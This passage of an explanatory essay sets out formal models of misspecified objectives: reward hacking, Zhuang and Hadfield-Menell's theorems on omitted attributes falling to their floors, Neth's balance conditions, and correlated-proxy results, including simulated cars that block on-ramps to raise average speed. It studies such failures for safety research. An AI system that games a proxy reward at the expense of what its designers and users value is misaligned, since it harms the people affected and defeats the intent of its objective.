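# Adding constraints and penalties to a misspecified objective: what formal models show

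## Objectives, attributes, penalties and constraints

An objective is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and an optimizer is whatever searches for outcomes that score well. The optimizer can be software, a firm with a sales target or a taxpayer facing a tax schedule. Problems arise when the person who wrote the objective cares about things the score leaves out. An optimizer gains nothing by protecting those things and may use them up to raise its score. A common repair keeps the old objective but prohibits or penalizes whatever went wrong. Economists, engineers and AI researchers have all modeled this repair mathematically.

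Objectives are often incomplete, mostly because what people care about is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples: people care about education but measure test scores, care about health but count steps, and care about welfare but track GDP. Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a system that maximizes a simplified reward behaves in ways its designers neither expected nor wanted.

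### A recommender that counts clicks

A content recommender is software that chooses which videos or posts a person sees next. YouTube admitted in the post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it had once designed its search results and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. A later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives the example of someone who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two suggestions lead to more fans doing the same. A system that measures success by clicks would count all three videos as successes, even though none of them showed the highlights.

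Suppose a video recommender maximizes clicks and nothing else. People may value clicks, which bring in advertising money, but they also care about viewers' satisfaction, the variety of videos and the well-being of the wider community. Each of these is an *attribute*, a feature of the world that people value and that someone could, at least in principle, measure. *True utility* is the function that scores an outcome by everything the designer values. The *proxy objective* is the function that the software maximizes, here the number of clicks. Satisfaction, variety and well-being count towards true utility but do not appear in the proxy, so they are *omitted attributes* (some authors write "unmentioned").

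Limits matter as much as preferences. The *feasible set* contains all the outcomes that resources and physical limits allow. A home page has a limited number of slots and a viewer has limited free time, so a slot that goes to a lurid thumbnail can't also go to a chemistry lecture. Without these limits, every attribute could rise at once, and a recommender could keep increasing clicks without making anyone worse off.

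True utility is a strong idealization. Nobody at a video company can write the function down, which is why the company needs a proxy. The function also has to specify every trade-off, such as how much extra variety makes up for a given loss of well-being. If the attributes stand for the welfare of different people, it has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Neth deliberately sets these problems aside, on the grounds that a proxy can go wrong even if all of them have answers. The choice of units doesn't matter, though, because doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves all the comparisons unchanged.

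Two studies of Twitter, now X, suggest that clicks and other forms of engagement are often not a good enough measure of what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users, and compared these with the users' stated values. Posts from accounts that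 users followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, while the values that the ranking tended to promote correlated negatively with them, at −0.15. A replication found the mismatch again for Democrats but a very slight match for Republicans, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the user.

Neither study measures true utility. Survey answers are also a proxy, with their own faults. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, angry and hostile posts became rarer, but users might also have seen more posts that agreed with their existing views.

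Leaving out an attribute is only one way for a proxy to go wrong. Neth points out that a proxy may also include all the right attributes but weigh them badly, or track something nobody values that tends to accompany something people do value. Omission is the simplest of these faults to model. X's feed looks partly like a case of bad weights. Epstein and colleagues found that users' likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, that their replies fitted much less well, and that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They leave to future experiments whether the heavy weight on replies causes the mismatch.

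YouTube responded to its own problem by changing the proxy. When it added watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent. It later added surveys, and now only videos rated four or five stars count as time well spent. Creators were also optimizing alongside the recommender. Some shortened their videos to raise their retention rates and others lengthened them to collect more minutes, and YouTube had to tell both groups that these tactics might backfire.

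### Three attributes and a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned a recommender into a small numerical model with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. A version with three attributes is easy to check by hand. Let x stand for clicks, y for the quality of what people watch and z for the well-being of the community. None of them can fall below 0. True utility is their plain sum, x + y + z, and an outcome is feasible if

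x² + y² + z² ≤ 100.

The budget of 100 represents viewers' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Because the attributes are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising x from 5 to 6 uses 11 units of the budget (36 − 25), while raising it from 8 to 9 uses 17 (81 − 64).

The system starts at (5, 5, 5), where true utility is 15. This state uses 75 of the 100 units, so at first one attribute can increase without any other decreasing. Once the total reaches 100, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

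The best feasible outcome has all three attributes at 5.77 and scores 17.32. For any three numbers, (x + y + z)² is at most 3(x² + y² + z²). Here the right-hand side is at most 300, so the sum can't exceed √300, or 17.32. The sum reaches that limit only when x = y = z = 10/√3, or 5.77. Using more of the budget doesn't always raise true utility. The outcome (9, 4, 1) uses 98 units, far more than the starting outcome, but has a lower true utility of 14.

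The example is artificial. Nobody measures community well-being on a scale where 5 has a definite meaning, the three attributes count equally only by assumption, and there is no uncertainty. But its true utility can be written down, unlike that of any real recommender, so any proxy, or any repair to a proxy, can be scored against it.

### Two kinds of patch

Neth quotes a well-known remark about omitted attributes from *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's contribution to a 2014 discussion on Edge.org. Russell (2014) considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He likens this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp: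 "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

The qualifier "often" is needed. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the remark is probably right when the system drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, but less obviously so when it only has to bring them to some plausible level. The word "unconstrained" also suggests the usual remedy, which is to constrain the variables that were left free.

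A *patch* is a constraint or penalty that a designer adds to a proxy objective to stop a bad result. Write s for an outcome, P(s) for its score on the proxy, and v(s) for the violation, meaning the measured amount by which the outcome breaks the designer's new rule (0 if it keeps to the rule). A *hard constraint* rules out every outcome that breaks the rule, however well it scores:

maximize P(s) subject to v(s) = 0.

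A penalty leaves those outcomes available and charges for them. The designer picks a number λ, the *penalty weight*, and the problem becomes

maximize P(s) − λ · v(s).

In both cases s ranges over the feasible set. The budget of 100 is mathematically a hard constraint too, but it differs from a patch because it describes the world and no designer can waive it, while a patch exists only because somebody thought of it.

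Suppose the proxy is clicks, x, and the new rule is that quality, y, must not fall below 5. The start is (5, 5, 5). Another feasible outcome, (6, 4, 5), has one more unit of clicks and breaks the rule by 1. A hard constraint rules this outcome out. Under a penalty with a weight of 2, it scores 6 − 2 = 4, less than the start's 5. With a weight of 0.5 it scores 5.5, so an optimizer choosing between the two would break the rule and accept the penalty. At a weight of 1 they tie. True utility is 15 in both cases, so the hard constraint in this instance forbids a trade that the designer has no reason to object to, which is an easily overlooked drawback of patches.

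Real platforms use something like both constraints and penalties. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a typical recommender removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates and ranks what is left. The removal works as a hard constraint, because no number of predicted clicks can bring a removed post back. YouTube likewise says that it has kept racy and violent videos out of its recommendations since 2011. It demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. That resembles a penalty, although the company gives no formula. By its own figures, the demotions that began in 2019 cut by 70 percent the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

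YouTube's reason for not banning these videos is that misinformation changes quickly and, unlike terrorism or child safety, often lacks a clear consensus. That is a sensible reason to prefer a penalty, because a designer who is unsure where to draw the line does less damage by penalizing doubtful cases than by forbidding them.

When the company demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, according to another of its figures. This is harder to reconcile with the notation, because a patch only removes options or makes them worse, so it can't raise a proxy score that is already as high as the system can get. If the recommender was maximizing watch time, it can't have been at the maximum before the demotion. The formal models mostly assume an optimizer that reaches the maximum, and real ones may fall well short.

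Both kinds of patch also depend on someone measuring the violation. YouTube has human evaluators rate videos, then trains classifiers to reproduce those ratings across the whole site. The ranking software uses the classifier's labels, so if the classifier misses a harmful video, v(s) is 0 for that video and the penalty is also 0, whatever the weight.

The main worry about patching is that when designers block one bad solution, the optimizer may settle on a similar one just outside the ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an imagined AI that maximizes human happiness and plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalize heroin, it switches to cocaine. This example shows that a patch can fail, but not how often patches fail or how much harm an imperfect one still prevents. That leaves the question of what one can prove about such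 patches, and under which assumptions.

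## What happens to attributes an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a broad class of problems, an optimizer that runs for long enough on an unpatched proxy pushes every omitted attribute down to the lowest value it can take. They also give a condition under which the resulting loss of true utility has no limit. The three-attribute recommender is a small instance of their model.

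### The model

The world has L attributes, and a state is a list of their values, s = (s₁, …, s_L). True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. The cost function C(s), which is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, measures how much of the world's resources a state uses. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute i has a lower bound, or floor, bᵢ. In the three-attribute example, U is x + y + z, C is x² + y² + z² − 100, and every floor is 0.

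The designer picks J of the L attributes, with J < L, and gives the agent a proxy Ũ that depends only on those J attributes. The proxy must be continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, but it needn't weight them correctly.

The agent starts from an initial state, and a rate function gives the direction and speed of change at each moment. The state at time t is the initial state plus all the changes up to t. Every state along the way must be feasible. In the long run, the proxy score must approach the highest score that any feasible state offers, or grow without limit if feasible scores have no upper bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise let the agent take any route at any speed, so their conclusions don't depend on a particular algorithm, but they also give no information about how long anything takes.

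The key assumption is that cost rises with every attribute. It means that all the attributes draw on one budget, so lowering any of them frees part of that budget for the agent to use on the others. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, compares the budget to money. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the whole phenomenon to an incomplete objective combined with shared resources.

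Some attributes don't fit this assumption. If viewers click more on a site they trust, eroding that trust would lower clicks without freeing any resources. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a hurried reader could think the results more general than they are.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

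Theorem 1 covers the case where the process converges, meaning that the state settles down towards some final state s\*. In that final state, every omitted attribute sits exactly at its floor. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the process settles at s\* and that some omitted attribute k is still above its floor.
2. Lower k by a small amount, keeping it above the floor. Cost is strictly increasing in k, so it drops, and some of the budget is now unspent.
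3. The proxy score has not changed, because the proxy doesn't depend on k.
4. Spend the freed budget on a rewarded attribute j. Since cost is continuous, a small enough rise in j stays within the budget.
5. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so the new state has a higher proxy score than s\*. But the process can only settle at a state with the highest feasible score, so it can't settle at s\*.

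Suppose a recommender that maximizes clicks has reached (8, 6, 0), which uses the whole budget of 100. Cutting quality from 6 to 5 frees 11 units, enough to raise clicks from 8 to 8.66. Further cuts in quality also free budget for clicks, until quality reaches 0.

From the usual start of (5, 5, 5), the system can first spend the 25 unused units on clicks, which raises x to 7.07. If it then cuts y and z equally to pay for further clicks, true utility changes as follows:

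| Clicks (x) | Quality (y) | Well-being (z) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 7.07 | 5 | 5 | 17.07 |
| 8.25 | 4 | 4 | 16.25 |
| 9.06 | 3 | 3 | 15.06 |
| 9.59 | 2 | 2 | 13.59 |
| 9.90 | 1 | 1 | 11.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A system that stopped at the second row would have come close to the best feasible total of 17.32. The process instead ends at (10, 0, 0), where true utility is 10, a third lower than at the start. Each unit of clicks gained also takes more from quality and well-being as the process goes on. The last step in the table adds 0.10 to clicks and lowers quality and well-being by one unit each. Another route, such as one that uses up well-being before reducing quality, ends in the same place, because (10, 0, 0) is the only feasible state with x at 10.

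Adding a second attribute to the proxy reduces the damage here but doesn't remove it. A recommender that maximizes x + y ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0), with a true utility of 14.14, below the initial 15. If the designer also gets the weights wrong and uses 2x + y, the recommender ends at (8.94, 4.47, 0), with a true utility of 13.42 and well-being again at 0.

Neth describes the same rise and fall in a university department that maximizes its publication count. At first the target improves the department's research. But time is limited, so its members eventually publish many variations of one paper, and the count keeps climbing while originality and significance drop. The academics probably know they are sacrificing quality, but Hadfield-Menell notes that a recommender system can't observe the true goal, so it can't detect the gap between that goal and its own objective.

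Theorem 1 makes precise Russell's remark that unconstrained variables often end up at extreme values. In this model, if the process converges, the omitted attributes always end up at their floors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may still be optimal, and Neth gives a simple example. Let the budget be x + y ≤ 5, with both floors at 0, and let true utility be x + 2y. An agent that maximizes y alone ends at (0, 5). That is also the best feasible state, because a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility.

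### When the loss has no limit

With squared attributes and floors at 0, true utility can only fall so far. To see what lower floors can do, take Neth's main example, which has two attributes, a true utility of x + y and the budget

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has both attributes at 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, and the agent maximizes x. If the floor of y is 0, then y falls to 0, which still uses 1 unit of the budget and leaves 19 for x. x rises to 4.25, so true utility is also 4.25. If the floor of y is −10, then y falls to −10, x rises to 4.32 and true utility is about −5.7. Lowering the floor by 10 therefore reduces y by 10 and raises x by only 0.07.

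With a floor of −100 on y, true utility would be about −95.7. Whatever the floor, x cannot exceed 4.32, where 2ˣ alone uses the whole budget. True utility therefore falls without limit as the floor drops. The exponential budget allows this because 2ʸ keeps shrinking as y falls, so lowering y always frees a little more budget. If the budget used squares instead, a value of −3 would use as much of it as a value of 3, so an agent would gain nothing by pushing an attribute below 0.

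Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this by calling optimization *u-costly* if it is certain to bring true utility down to a chosen level u or lower, whatever route the agent takes. More exactly, if the proxy score settles at its highest possible value, true utility must end at or below u. If the score only returns repeatedly towards its highest value, true utility must repeatedly come down to u or lower, or arbitrarily close to u. In the exponential example with a floor of 0, maximizing x is 5-costly but not 4-costly, because true utility ends at 4.25.

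Theorem 2 shows that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. The second is that, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is closed (it includes its boundary) and bounded (it fits inside some finite box). A disc is compact only if it includes its edge, and the region on one side of a line is never compact because it is unbounded. The set in the theorem contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint and has utility of at least u. It ignores the floors, so it may include attribute values that are impossible in the real world. If the set is compact, moving far enough in any direction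 leads to a state that violates the resource constraint or has utility below u. The set is compact in the exponential example. It is bounded because neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so if the two must add up to at least u, neither can be lower than u − 4.32.

The proof that compactness makes every proxy costly reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. For any given u, the feasible states that have a true utility of at least u and respect the floors of every attribute except k form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Taking a little of k away from that state and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute produces a state with a higher proxy score than any in the set. If the floor of k is low enough to permit this exchange, an agent that approaches the maximum proxy score must leave the set, and its true utility then drops below u. In the exponential example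 with u = 0, the state in the set with the most x is (4.32, −4.32), so maximizing x under any floor on y below −4.32 ends with a negative true utility.

For the opposite direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without compactness they can construct a proxy, and a route to its maximum, along which true utility keeps returning to u or above. Neth's linear budget illustrates this. With x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y, an agent that maximizes y when the floor of x is −10 ends at (−10, 15), where true utility is 20. Lowering the floor of x improves the outcome. Maximizing x with the floor of y at −10 would end at (15, −10), with a true utility of −5, but the theorem requires every possible proxy to cause harm, so one harmless proxy is enough to violate the condition. Without floors, this linear world has no best state, because true utility keeps rising as x falls. Compactness excludes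 such worlds, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it in the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), to guarantee that a best state exists.

A NeurIPS reviewer paraphrased Theorem 2 as the claim that moving arbitrarily far fails to ruin utility only if one can move arbitrarily far without ruining it, which makes it sound close to a tautology. Less obviously, the theorem holds for every incomplete proxy, so under compactness the designer cannot avoid ruining utility by choosing the proxy's attributes or weights carefully.

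Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of true utility, however low, there is a floor low enough to allow it. They do not prove that a given proxy drives true utility arbitrarily low in a given world. Neth objects to compactness as an account of proxy failure partly by questioning whether real floors are that low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in a different model. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy, while an agent with suitably constrained capabilities can improve on the present.

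### The recommender simulation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated their four-attribute recommender, which has the same budget of 100 as the three-attribute version and a plain sum of the attributes as its true utility. In their scenario, the site starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being begin high. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

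In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility rose at first as the optimizer improved the proxy, then leveled off and dropped quickly while the proxy score stayed high. They repeated the simulation for all six possible pairs of proxy attributes, and in every case true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The starting values and floors are not stated, but the end of each run can be calculated if the proxy is the plain sum of two attributes and every floor is 0. The optimizer finishes with 7.07 of each rewarded attribute and none of the other two. The total is 14.14 whichever pair the designer chose, against a best feasible total of 20. Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 16. An optimizer of revenue and quality can raise both to 3.74 before it has to cut diversity or well-being, so the total rises to 19.48 and then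 falls to 14.14. With an optimizer of diversity and well-being, the total rises only to 17.56 before falling to 14.14.

So the decline for every pair depends on a good starting point, because all six proxies would leave people better off if the start were worth less than 14.14. The simulation doesn't illustrate unlimited loss either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the decline to Theorem 2, but that theorem needs a cost function that always rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when the attribute is above 0. If the floors were lowered below 0, every run would still end at 14.14. The simulation also uses no data from a real platform, and the conference meta-review of their paper lists applicability to current systems among the reviewers' concerns.

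### Diminishing returns

The early rise and later fall come from how much each attribute is worth relative to what it costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the gain in true utility per unit of budget spent on that attribute, for a small change. When true utility is a plain sum and costs are squares, the sensitivity of an attribute with value v is 1/(2v). At the start assumed above, revenue stands at 2 and has a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity stands at 6 and has a sensitivity of 0.083. Moving a little budget from diversity to revenue is therefore a good trade. Once revenue has reached 7 and diversity has dropped to 1, the sensitivities are 0.071 and 0.5, and the same trade loses about seven times as much as it gains. The proxy score goes up in both cases, so the optimizer makes both trades.

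Proposition 1 uses sensitivity to give a sufficient condition for compactness, and so for the conclusion of Theorem 2. It has three parts:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and it tends to 0.
- True utility and cost are both additively separable, which means that each is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- An extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount η, however low the attribute already is.

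The argument uses a straight line out from any state. If no attribute falls along the line, cost keeps rising until the budget runs out. Otherwise, some attributes fall while others rise. The rising ones yield less and less true utility per unit of budget, and the falling ones yield at least as much as before, so beyond some point every exchange lowers true utility. These losses don't shrink toward zero, because each unit an attribute gives up frees at least η, the minimum cost, and that budget yielded more true utility in the falling attribute than it does in the rising ones. True utility therefore falls below any chosen level far enough along the line.

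The condition isn't necessary. In the exponential example, the sensitivity to y shrinks towards 0 as y falls, so no fixed η exists, yet the compactness condition holds. The linear example fails because its sensitivities are 1 for x and 2 for y at every state, so an agent that keeps exchanging x for y never reaches a point where the exchange turns bad.

Diminishing returns are plausible for a recommender, since a viewer's hundredth sensational video probably adds less value than the first. Separability is less plausible, because it implies that more variety on a home page is worth the same to viewers whether the videos are good or terrible.

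## When omission does harm: the conditions and the objections to them

Theorem 1 leaves open whether anyone should mind that omitted attributes end at their floors. Neth sets out the argument against proxies in three steps:

1. Maximizing the proxy brings every omitted attribute down to its floor.
2. It is bad for every omitted attribute to be at its floor.
3. Therefore maximizing the proxy is bad.

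Theorem 1 supports step 1, provided that the process converges and the agent can lower the attributes. In 2020 a NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper rejected the model because it assumes an agent that can perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for particular tasks and test them before use. A video recommender, for example, can't lower a river's water quality, whatever its objective omits. Neth accepts that a lack of control may prevent harm but thinks it unwise to rely on this. The reviewer's objection also weakens as systems take on broader tasks.

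Step 2 needs its own argument, because an attribute's floor can be a good value for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer the compactness condition of Theorem 2, which requires that, for every number u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u form a compact set. Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

### Too weak and too strong

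Compactness is too weak a condition because it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. In the exponential example, with a true utility of x + y and floors at 0, an agent that maximizes x ends at (4.25, 0). True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, since it depends on neither the starting state nor the floors, so it doesn't determine whether true utility falls or rises.

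Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the low floor as one of their two criteria, so this is not an error in the theorem. But whether a proxy does harm can depend on a small difference in the floor. If the floor of y were −0.3 instead of 0, the world that started at (2, 2) would end at 3.96, slightly worse off than before.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every true utility function with a lower bound. For example, if true utility never drops below 0, then for u = −1 the set in the condition contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint. That set is unbounded, so it is not compact, because an attribute can be lowered forever and lowering it only saves resources.

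Yet a limit on how bad things can get doesn't make proxies safe. Neth's example replaces x + y with the sigmoid function

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which squeezes every sum into the range between 0 and 1 while keeping larger sums ahead of smaller ones. It ranks all states exactly as x + y does. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and an agent that maximizes x still ends at (4.25, 0), but compactness now fails.

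The second objection is fairly easy to fix. Theorem 2 requires true utility to fall below every number u, which is impossible for a function with a lower limit, so one could require compactness only at levels above that limit. The sigmoid example then meets the condition. For instance, the states that score at least 0.5 are those where x + y is at least 0, and the ones that satisfy the budget form a compact set. The proof that compactness makes proxies costly handles one level at a time, so it still works at these levels. The first objection remains, because the condition still does not depend on where the world started or how low the floors are.

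### Two balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, an agent maximizing the proxy settles with every omitted attribute at its floor, so under Minimal Balance it can't settle at a state that maximizes true utility.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute k starts above its floor and every feasible state with k at its floor has lower true utility than the starting state. By Theorem 1, k ends at its floor, so people end up worse off than they started. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but Minimal Balance can hold without it.

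The table tests the conditions on four small worlds, all with floors at 0.

| World and proxy | Start | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | True utility, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, utility x + y, proxy x | (3, 3) | holds | holds | holds | 6 to 4.25 |
| The same | (2, 2) | holds | holds | fails | 4 to 4.25 |
| The same budget and proxy, utility σ(x + y) | (3, 3) | fails | holds | holds | 0.9975 to 0.9859 |
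| 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, utility x + 2y, proxy y | (1, 1) | holds | fails | fails | 3 to 7.17 |

In the last world, a given level of x uses eight times as much of the budget as the same level of y, and each unit of x is worth half as much as a unit of y. The best feasible state therefore has no x, and optimizing a proxy that omits x reaches that state. Actual Balance is correct in all four rows.

It also holds for the three-attribute recommender that starts at (5, 5, 5). The best feasible state without any community well-being is (7.07, 7.07, 0), which scores 14.14, compared with 15 at the start. Any proxy that omits well-being therefore leaves people worse off once the process settles, whatever weights it gives to clicks and quality.

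Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose the recommender starts at (4.5, 4.5, 4.5), with a true utility of 13.5. The state (7.07, 7.07, 0) is now better than the start, so Actual Balance fails, yet a recommender that maximizes only clicks still ends at (10, 0, 0), with a true utility of 10. Actual Balance tests the omitted attributes one at a time, but under Theorem 1 they all fall to their floors together. A condition that tested them jointly would cover this case, because no feasible state with neither quality nor well-being has a true utility above 10.

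Neth argues that both conditions are plausible outside toy worlds. He supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, a good settlement would hardly leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. For Actual Balance, he appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that one shouldn't tear down a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. He gives the example of his university department, whose papers have some significance now, and no number of extra publications would make up for losing all of that significance.

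This argument is persuasive where the status quo is decent. It is weaker where the status quo is poor, because the starting state is then a low standard for comparison, as it would be in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute simulation if the site started below 14.14. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the facts of each case, including some judgment of how bad the floor would be.

Both balance conditions require less precision about value than compactness does. The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the all-purpose agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also doubted that a single number can represent human preferences, which are often only partly ordered. Rescaling utility can make compactness, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state it, fail without changing the order of any two states, as with the sigmoid. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Actual Balance requires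 only comparisons between the starting state and states with k at its floor, so someone who can't say how much worse a ruined department is than the present one can still accept the condition.

Measuring the size of the harm requires numbers. If s₀ is the starting state and s\* the state that maximizes the proxy, Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest feasible true utility minus U(s\*), and *actual proxy loss* as U(s₀) − U(s\*). For the recommender that maximizes clicks from (5, 5, 5), the ideal loss is 7.32 and the actual loss is 5. In the world that starts at (2, 2), the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is −0.25, so maximizing the proxy raised true utility but missed most of the possible gain. The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find out the true utility and maximize it instead of the proxy.

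### Proxies that merely correlate with what people value

All of these proxies contain some of the attributes people value, but a proxy may also contain none of them. Suppose people care only about x, the proxy is y, and the states that occur in ordinary life are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). x and y are perfectly correlated across these states. But under the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, an agent that maximizes y ends at (0, 4.25), where true utility is 0.

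Theorem 1 covers this case. Its proof assumes that the cost and the proxy increase with their attributes but, as Neth points out, not that true utility does. This partly answers a NeurIPS reviewer who called Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption of strictly increasing utility unjustified. Both balance conditions also hold here. The best feasible state is (4.25, 0), where x is above its floor, and every state with x at 0 is worse than (3, 3).

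Theorem 2 does not apply here. True utility is x alone, so y can decrease without limit and not lower it, which makes the set in the compactness condition unbounded. The theorem's conclusion could not hold either, because a proxy consisting only of x would omit y and still be identical to true utility. None of these results apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly, since it omits nothing.

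*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking, as the paper defines it, occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy is the point of comparison here, as the starting state is in Actual Balance.

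One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still and their commutes became arbitrarily long.

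The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs in each of their five environments. Higher is better, and values can be compared only within a row.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
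| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every environment. But earlier research had used three of the five environments as examples of reward hacking, so the table shows that the definition fits known cases, not how common such cases are. In the chatbot row, the "true" reward is a larger model of human preferences, which is also a proxy. The last column uses the best penalty weight that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and a designer who can't see the true reward would have to choose the weight another way.

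The penalty comes from a bound on how badly a correlated proxy can mislead. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's mix of situations and actions has drifted from that of the base policy. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and grows quickly if the policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

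(G − √((1 − r²) · D)) / r.

With a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of G = 0.5 and a drift of D = 0.36, the policy's true reward must rise by at least 0.175. If the same proxy gain requires a drift of D = 1, the bound falls to −0.125 and no longer rules out harm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by finding the worst true reward that the correlation permits. This raises the first bound to 0.20 but leaves the second negative.

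Both bounds assume that the policy does nothing that the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation imposes no constraint in situations the base policy never visits, so the worst permitted reward there can be arbitrarily low. An agent that blocks an on-ramp indefinitely comes close to this case, because human drivers hardly ever do that.

### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

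A designer might hope to do better by checking the proxy against human judgment across all possible states, including unusual ones. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate such a proxy must be before optimizing it is safe. They give each state a human value f and an agent's value g, both from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). They call g *catastrophic* if optimizing it ever harder brings expected human value down to that of the worst state, for any optimization method and any initial probabilities that make every state possible.

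Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
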